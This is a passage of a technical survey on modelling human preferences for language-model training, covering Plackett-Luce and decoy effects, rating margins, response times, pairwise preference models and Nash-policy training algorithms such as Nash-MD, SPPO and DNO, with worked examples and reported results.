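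Plackett-Luce relies on Luce's choice axiom for every choice in the series, so near-duplicates distort its rewards. In the earlier example of a refusal, a full answer and a paraphrase of that answer, suppose labellers pick the refusal first half the time and split their other first choices equally between the two versions of the answer. The refusal's fitted reward is then 0.69 higher than each version's, even though labellers would still choose either version half the time in a direct comparison with the refusal.

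*Decoys* cause a different failure, which Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated with consumer choices in 1982. When they added an option that was clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other, the option that beat the decoy became more popular. Suppose labellers are evenly split between a short answer and a long, thorough one. The developer adds a third answer that is as long as the second but less thorough. If 60% now choose the thorough answer, 38% the short one and 2% the decoy, the gap between the fitted scores of the first two answers rises from 0 to 0.46.

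Correlated noise can explain the effect of near-duplicates, but not an increase in an existing option's share when a new option is added. In any random-utility model whose noise does not depend on the list of options, a new option can only take choices away from the others. Such an increase therefore means that the list changed how people valued the existing option.

Showing labellers only two responses at a time avoids decoys, whereas splitting a ranking into pairs afterwards does not, because the labeller has already seen the whole list. The consumer experiments do not show how strong the decoy effect is for long texts. A developer could measure it by having labellers compare some of the same responses both in pairs and in lists.

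### Ratings and margins

A labeller who says that one response is "much better" provides information that a plain choice leaves out. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the Rao-Kupper model as an *ordered logit*, a standard model for graded answers, with symmetric thresholds. A rating scale simply adds more of them:

P(rating of at least k in favour of a) = σ( r(a) − r(b) − α_k )

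Graded ratings help most when the winner is obvious. At a reward gap of 5, a plain choice gives a Fisher information of 0.0066 about the gap. If the threshold for "much better" is 4, labellers use that rating 73% of the time, and the split between "much better" and everything else gives 0.197, about 30 times as much. The model assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". This difference doesn't cancel out, whereas a labeller's general strictness does in a plain comparison.

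A simpler approach uses the rating as a *margin* m in the ordinary loss:

−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − m )

Adding a margin that grows with the strength of the rating trains the model to put the preferred response further ahead, but it also changes the meaning of the rewards. If a response wins 73% of its comparisons and every label has a margin of 1, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.65, compared with 1 without the margin. Guo and colleagues tested a margin method called ODPO on UltraFeedback pairs without ties. ODPO had an accuracy of 76.8% and scored 5.95 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 76.4% and 5.94 for DPO.

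For decisive answers, the Rao-Kupper loss is a margin loss with m = α, as Chen and colleagues note. This margin may explain why tie models sometimes help even when the data contain no ties. Liu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on such data, correcting for ties they assumed labellers had broken at random. Two language-model judges preferred its responses to those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of decisive comparisons. Liu and colleagues had assumed that equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, but when the same judges were asked to identify ties in the dataset, they marked only 847 and 3,553 of more than 160,000 pairs. The extra margin therefore seems more likely than hidden ties to explain the improvement.

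Labellers can also explain their choices in written critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on such critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, but their model compares two responses rather than scoring each one separately.

### Response times

When labellers always choose a over b, their choices show that a scores higher but set no upper limit on the difference in scores. Response times can help estimate that difference, because people generally decide faster when it is large.

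The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology makes this precise. While a labeller considers two options, noisy impressions add up over time, drifting towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap. The labeller answers when the total reaches a fixed threshold in either direction. The chance of choosing a is then σ(r(a) − r(b)), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, if the rewards have the right scale. The average decision time for a gap g, relative to that for two equally good options, is

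T(g) = (2/g) · tanh(g/2)

| Reward gap | Better option wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Twenty labellers would probably all choose the better option at a gap of 5 and at a gap of 10, so their choices could not distinguish the two. Their average time would be about half as long at the larger gap, which twenty answers would usually be enough to notice. The model also gives a simple estimate:

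gap = 2 · (share choosing a − share choosing b) / (average decision time)

If everyone chooses a, this is 2 divided by the average time, which is finite, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit has no finite value. Li and co-authors applied the idea to preference-based bandits in 2024 and found that response times help most on easy questions, where choices alone reveal the least about strength of preference.

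Collecting the times requires no extra work from labellers, but the formula needs the time spent deciding, excluding the time spent reading. Separating the two seems feasible for the short clips used by Christiano and colleagues. With two page-long answers, reading would take up most of the time and would vary with their length. Cautious people also take longer over every decision, so the developer needs several comparisons from each labeller to adjust for individual speed.

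### Predicting winners without their opponents

Sun and colleagues change the training task instead of the data. They split each comparison into two separate examples, label the preferred response 1 and the other 0, and train an ordinary classifier that never sees the opponent. If f(x, y) is the classifier's estimate of a response's log-odds of winning, the loss for the two examples is

−log σ( f(x, y_w) ) − log( 1 − σ( f(x, y_l) ) )

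The developer then uses f as the reward. The labels stay the same, but the probability of a win no longer has to depend on a difference between two scores. The developer can also use methods such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which do not fit easily into a network that scores two responses and subtracts one score from the other.

A response's score depends on which other responses it was compared with. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and every pair compared equally often, the best response wins 80.6% of its comparisons and the middle one wins half. Their log-odds of winning are 1.42 and 0, so the order is correct, but the gap is 1.42 instead of the true gap of 1.

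Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the labellers, with added noise that made between 5% and 38% of labels wrong. They trained small reward models on embeddings of the responses, then used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. They measured how much the picks improved on the base model according to the simulated labeller's noise-free reward.

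The classifiers generally did better, including when they used a neural network like the one used for Bradley-Terry. At a fixed noise level, they were consistently ahead with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Their lead was largest when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

The classifiers did better even though the simulated labels followed a Bradley-Terry model with adjustable noise, so their advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited, noisy data. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier would work as well in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

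The same study tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which had looked better in theory. These comparisons improved results substantially when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, but made little difference when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the pairs of similar quality. The labellers were simulated, though, so the benefit with real people may be smaller.

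### Why none of these models can represent a cycle

All of these models still give each response one number, and they predict that the response with the higher number will win a direct comparison more often than it loses. They therefore can't represent a Condorcet cycle, whatever the link, threshold or margin. More informative answers would only make the estimates of the gaps between these numbers more precise. To represent a cycle, a model has to give a number to each pair of responses instead of to each response.

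## Modelling pairs directly and training for a Nash policy

A preference model can score a pair of responses with a network that reads both together, or it can give each response a short list of numbers and combine the two lists. Either way, the developer no longer has a reward to maximise. When preferences form a cycle, no response in it beats all the others, so training needs a different goal.

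### Networks that read both responses

A developer can train a language model to predict the label from the prompt and both responses. Munos and co-authors did this for summaries in 2023. They told the model it was an expert rater, gave it a text and two summaries, and asked it to answer 1 or 2. They used one of the model's output scores as the log-odds that the first summary is better. The prediction for one pair does not constrain the others, so the model can learn any pattern of preferences.

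In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that these predictions depend on the order of the responses, because a language model processes text from left to right. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a network might predict a 70% chance that response *a* wins when *a* comes first, and a 45% chance that *b* wins when *b* comes first, although the two should add up to 100%. Averaging the two orders puts *a*'s chance at 62.5% but doubles the number of runs. A reward model scores 50 responses in 50 runs, while a pair network needs 1,225 runs to compare every pair, or 2,450 in both orders.

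### An embedding for each response

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. It reads each response once and outputs an embedding, here a list of 2k numbers. In the simplest case each response has two numbers, and the log-odds that labellers prefer a to b are

ℓ(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping a and b changes only the sign of the product, which makes it *skew-symmetric*, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with the first number as the reward. With longer embeddings, the model adds up several such products.

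Suppose labellers prefer a to b 70% of the time, b to c 80% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. The log-odds around this cycle are 0.85, 1.39 and 0.41, and these embeddings reproduce them:

a = (1, 0),  b = (0, 0.85),  c = (−1.64, −0.41)

If we draw the embeddings as arrows from a common centre, each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Response b is a quarter turn anticlockwise from a, c is slightly more than a quarter turn from b, and a is just under half a turn from c, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

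Two numbers per response are enough to represent any preferences among three responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are always enough for n responses. In their experiments, they used between two and eight numbers per response, fixed the length of each embedding at 1, and weighted each product according to the prompt.

### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add an ordinary reward to the GPM:

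ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + (skew-symmetric product of the embeddings)

The reward is meant to capture the part of the preferences that a ranking can express, and the product is meant to capture the remaining, cyclic part. Any set of log-odds splits into these two parts in exactly one way if the cyclic part must average zero for every response. A response's reward is then its average log-odds against all responses, itself included. In the example, the rewards are 0.15 for a, 0.18 for b and −0.33 for c, and the cyclic part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a.

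The separate reward helps when one response beats every member of a cycle. A GPM with two numbers per response cannot represent this, because a response beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, while the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle. In the hybrid model, a high enough reward lets the dominant response beat them all. Huang and colleagues also argue that no fixed number of dimensions lets the GPM represent a dominant response for every cycle. However, their proof holds the cycle's embeddings fixed, so it shows that training could produce embeddings that rule out a dominant response, but not that all possible embeddings do.

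In practice, the model does not fully separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The cyclic part averages zero only if the embeddings do, and in one trained model the embeddings averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The product therefore probably contains some of the ranking, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic the labellers' preferences are.

### Tests of the pair models

Both papers test their models on cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each response on four criteria. They made the cycles by switching criteria between pairs. For instance, a beats b on honesty, b beats c on helpfulness, and c beats a on truthfulness. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the GPM predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. No single score can get more than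 two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the limit for Bradley-Terry was 66.7%. Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that was better on all the criteria. Their hybrid learned that response's wins faster than the GPM and ended with higher accuracy. These tests show that the models can learn cycles when the data contain them, but they don't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

The table shows accuracy on two public benchmarks, with the best embedding size each paper tried.

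| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2025 results | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | |
| RewardBench, 2025 results | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | |
| RewardBench, 2026 retraining | Gemma 2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, 2026 retraining | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

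The GPM's largest gain, 7.4 percentage points, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues trained all the models themselves, mostly because their Bradley-Terry model was better. The remaining gains are unlikely to come from representing cycles, because these benchmarks test whether a model ranks good answers above bad ones, and one score per answer could do that perfectly. The additional numbers may instead help by making the network easier to train.

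Policies trained on the GPM's preferences also wrote longer responses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaEval 2, these policies had higher raw win rates than policies trained on a Bradley-Terry reward. But after three iterations, the Bradley-Terry policies had higher length-adjusted win rates in all four comparisons, for instance 42.2% against 37.7%. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues' hybrid had a length-adjusted win rate of 43.0%, against 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, both had 40.6%.

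### A policy that no other policy beats

A pair model predicts preferences but does not specify which response to produce. We can define a goal by treating the preference function as a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and a labeller decides which response wins. The players may randomise, so each picks a policy. P(π over π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats one from π′.

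A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In a cycle no single response achieves this, but some randomised policy always does if the number of responses is finite. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which a player who has to reveal their policy first can guarantee as high a win rate as one who sees the opponent's policy before choosing. The second player can always copy the first player's policy and win half the time, so the first player can also guarantee winning at least half the time. Voting theorists call a Nash policy a *maximal lottery*, an idea that dates from 1965, and machine learning papers also call it a *von Neumann winner* or *minimax winner*.

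In the cycle above, the Nash policy produces a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Always b | 30% | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Always c | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Nash policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

When three responses form a preference cycle, the Nash policy gives each a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. Labellers prefer b to c 80% of the time, c to a 60% and a to b 70%. These rates exceed an even split by 30, 10 and 20 points, so the weights of a, b and c are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2. Borda scores tie a and b and put c last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally frequent pairs gives the same ranking, with a and b scoring 0.41 above c, so a policy trained on it would learn to avoid c. But c is the only response that labellers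 prefer to a, and without it even the best mixture of a and b loses 53% of its comparisons against the strongest opponent.

Most algorithms also include a KL penalty for both players. The first player's payoff is then

P(π over π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one Nash policy π\*, and it satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y over π\*) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula resembles the one for standard RLHF, with the reward replaced by the win rate against the policy itself. Starting from a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often, it gives:

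| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 31% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so win rates against the policy are nearly the Borda scores, and b ranks above c. The game changes this order only when the penalty is weak enough.

### Nash-MD

Munos and co-authors introduced the game to language-model training, together with an algorithm, Nash-MD, where MD stands for *mirror descent*. The algorithm needs a pairwise preference model and repeats three steps, with a step size η.

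1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π̄_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Use the preference model to estimate how often each response beats a response from this mixture.
3. Raise the probability of responses with a high win rate: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̄_t(y) · exp( η · P(y over π̄_t) ).

Suppose training starts with all three responses equally likely. The first update makes a and b more likely and c less likely. As a becomes more likely, b's win rate falls, because a beats b. Later c recovers, because it beats a. The repeated pull towards the reference policy damps this cycling. Munos and co-authors prove that with exact updates and step sizes that shrink on a suitable schedule, the latest policy converges to the Nash policy of the game with the KL penalty.

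A language model cannot compute the mixture exactly, because that would require summing over all possible texts. Munos and co-authors instead mix the two policies one token at a time and replace the exact update with a policy-gradient step on sampled responses.

### Self-play

*Self-play preference optimisation* (SPO), by Swamy and co-authors (2024), trains only one policy, because two learners in a symmetric game would make the same updates if they started from the same policy. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, a labeller or preference model compares them with each other, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This reward is a single number, but it changes with the policy, so it can reflect cyclic preferences, which a fixed score cannot.

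SPPO, a method with nearly the same name, replaces reinforcement learning with a squared loss. For each sampled response y, it minimises

( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η · ( P(y over π_t) − ½ ) )²

Training makes a response more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons with the current policy's other responses, and less likely if it wins less than half. Huang and colleagues estimate each win rate from five responses per prompt. They also use SPPO's published setting of η = 1,000, at which a response with a 60% win rate should become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Training stops long before reaching that increase, so the result depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps.

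Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) does not estimate win rates. The policy generates pairs of responses, a labeller picks the winner of each, and the loss for a pair is

( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²

where h is the shift in log-odds towards the winner, relative to the mixture π̄_t from Nash-MD. Each round is thus a round of IPO with new pairs, the current policy as the opponent and the mixture as the reference. IPO itself keeps its opponent fixed. In the example, with all three responses equally common in the data and a very weak penalty, IPO would produce a and b equally often and never c.

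Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), by Rosset and co-authors (2024), uses the same logarithmic loss as DPO. It defines the reward of a response as its win rate against the current policy and trains the new policy to match σ(the difference between two responses' win rates). Two win rates differ by at most 1, so this target never exceeds 73%. The practical version, DNO-Prct, is cruder. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe its steps:

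1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a stronger model adds its own.
2. A language model rates every response against a rubric.
3. The algorithm keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a wide enough margin, and adds some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Ordinary DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with the current policy as the reference.

DNO-Prct sets the target for each pair at 100% instead of at most 73%, so it loses the bounded targets that distinguish the theoretical version of DNO from DPO.

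### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs for SPO, SPPO and the theoretical version of DNO concern the average of all the policies from T rounds. To use this average, a developer would keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. The largest margin by which any opponent can beat the average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

The latest policy has no such guarantee. In the example, the Nash policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent. If w(y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy, an exact self-play update without a KL penalty changes the divergence KL(π\* ‖ π_t) by

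log( Σ π_t(y) · exp( η·w(y) ) ) − η/2

A policy wins half the time on average against itself, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average exponent, so this change is never negative. Unless the latest policy starts at the Nash policy, every update therefore moves it further away, and it never reaches the Nash policy. The KL penalty in Nash-MD and INPO prevents this if the steps are small enough.

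Rosset and co-authors also prove that each exact DNO update produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time. This does not guarantee progress when preferences are cyclic. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, then a policy that moves from c to b to a and back to c beats its predecessor at every step.

These proofs also assume that the algorithm knows the preference function. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study the case where it must learn from labels on its own samples. They construct a problem in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, their bound implies that INPO has at least a 50% chance of still being far from the Nash policy after nine billion samples. At β = 0.1, the bound is too weak to be useful. As with online DPO, the cause is that the algorithm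 only gets labels for responses that its policy already tends to produce.

Nan and colleagues' algorithm, ENPO, trains a second policy to find opponents about which the data contain little information. It then compares this policy's responses with those of earlier policies. The number of samples it needs no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. They report that a simplified version beat the RLHF and Nash methods they tried on Llama 3 8B, using the same amount of computation.

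### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues reimplemented DNO-Prct from its published description and ran it for three rounds on two open models. GPT-4o wrote the additional responses and rated all the candidates. It also judged the trained models' responses against its own on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% |
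| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% |

When larger open models from the same families did the rating instead, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral. In separate experiments, removing the stronger model's responses, removing the pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that the stronger model won lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points. Changing the number of responses per prompt from one to seven made a difference of at most 2.1 points.

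Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance. Using GPT-4o as both teacher and judge is a more serious problem. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on data the judge had generated. They also did not test how much plain supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's responses would achieve. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO received little tuning and scored below the original models, so the experiment does not show whether DNO is better than those methods.

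The gains also don't show that cycles matter. GPT-4o gave each response its own rating, and the algorithm derived the pairs from those ratings, so the pairs cannot form a cycle. New responses in each round and help from a stronger teacher could explain the improvement without the game.

### When a best response exists

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the response with the highest reward beats every other, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy and standard RLHF both always produce it. The pairwise model then offers no benefit, and it has more to learn from the same labels. Lee and Chen's tennis results suggest that accuracy may even fall slightly.

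Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if every labeller follows it, which is why a Nash policy has a better guarantee on distortion than RLHF. With a KL penalty, the two methods differ even when the pooled preferences follow Bradley-Terry, because a win rate has an upper limit and a reward does not. IPO also has the benefit of a bounded objective, without solving a game.

A Nash policy also produces only responses in the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Otherwise the set contains the responses in the leading cycle. Suppose a policy sometimes produced a response outside the set. An opponent playing the Nash policy of the game restricted to the set would win at least half its comparisons with the inside responses and more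 than half with the outside ones. The first policy would then win less than half its comparisons overall, so it could not be a Nash policy. Producing only responses in the Smith set is called *Smith consistency*, and a Bradley-Terry fit lacks it. In the earlier example with five labellers, the Smith set contained only c, but the fit put a first.

Shi, Liu and co-authors worked out in 2025 which payoffs can replace the win probability in the game and still preserve Smith consistency. The log-odds that Zhang and colleagues use in their training method preserve it, because they are positive exactly when a response wins more than half the time. Adding a KL penalty removes the guarantee, because the penalty gives some probability to every response that the reference policy produces.

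### Random answers

A Nash policy may give different answers to the same question. In the example, a sixth of users would get b, although 70% of labellers prefer a. This hardly matters for a poem, but someone asking about a medicine could reasonably object that the answer depended on chance.

Language models already sample their answers, and a Nash policy randomises between responses only if there is no Condorcet winner. Any fixed answer then loses to some alternative. The best fixed answer in the example is a, which loses to c 60% of the time, and a developer who values consistency could accept that. If the cycle comes from three equal groups with different favourites, as in the earlier voting example, randomising also gives each group its favourite a third of the time.

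The weights are harder to defend. Suppose a improves, so that labellers prefer it to b 90% of the time instead of 70%, and nothing else changes. The Nash policy then produces a only 37.5% of the time, down from 50%, while c rises from 33% to 50%. Because b has become a weaker opponent for a, the policy gives more weight to c, which still beats a. This makes sense as a strategy against an opponent, but a chatbot's users are not playing against it, and few developers would want a better answer to appear less often.

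### Errors in the preference model

Small errors in the preference model can also change a Nash policy drastically. If the first two probabilities in the example stay the same but labellers prefer a to c 51% of the time, a beats both alternatives and the Nash policy always produces it. If the preference model estimates that 51% as 49%, the policy produces a 59% of the time, b 2% and c 39%.

Errors in the estimated preferences change the policy's answers far more than they change its guarantee. If every estimated probability is within ε of the truth, the policy still wins at least ½ − ε of the time against any opponent. But a preference model can be accurate on typical responses and badly wrong on rare ones, and an algorithm that searches for winning responses may find rare responses that the model wrongly favours.

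Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, measure how much this matters for a method that leaves the language model unchanged. *Best-of-Nash* draws N responses from the model, has a preference model compare all the pairs, solves for the Nash policy among these N responses, and draws the answer from it. They measure the result by the *duality gap*, which here is twice the strongest opponent's win rate, minus 1. It is zero for a Nash policy and 0.2 for always producing a in the first example. With enough samples, the gap is at most

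3 · ε · C

where ε is the typical error of the preference model on pairs of the model's own responses. C measures how poorly those responses cover the alternatives, and works out as one divided by the probability of the rarest response. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant.

With ten equally likely responses, C is 10. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the typical error is below 3.3 percentage points. At that level the theorem requires about 160 samples, or 13,000 comparisons. For free text, the rarest response is so improbable that the bound is useless. In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. On summaries of Reddit posts, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model, as did a faster variant that replaces the exact solution with repeated updates.

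Another approach, from *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), allows for errors in the estimated preference function by letting the opponent choose both a policy and any preference function within a set distance ρ of the estimate. The distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the KL divergences between the estimated and chosen probabilities. Changing 51% to 49% for one pair adds only 0.0008 to the distance, so even a small ρ protects against reversals of near-ties. Someone still has to choose ρ, and a large value makes the policy cautious even about well-established preferences.

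The exact problem is too hard to solve efficiently, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with a known limit on its error and prove that the average policy converges. In small constructed games, their policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. Language-model judges also preferred its summaries in five of six set-ups. Ahmed and colleagues note that these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantees.
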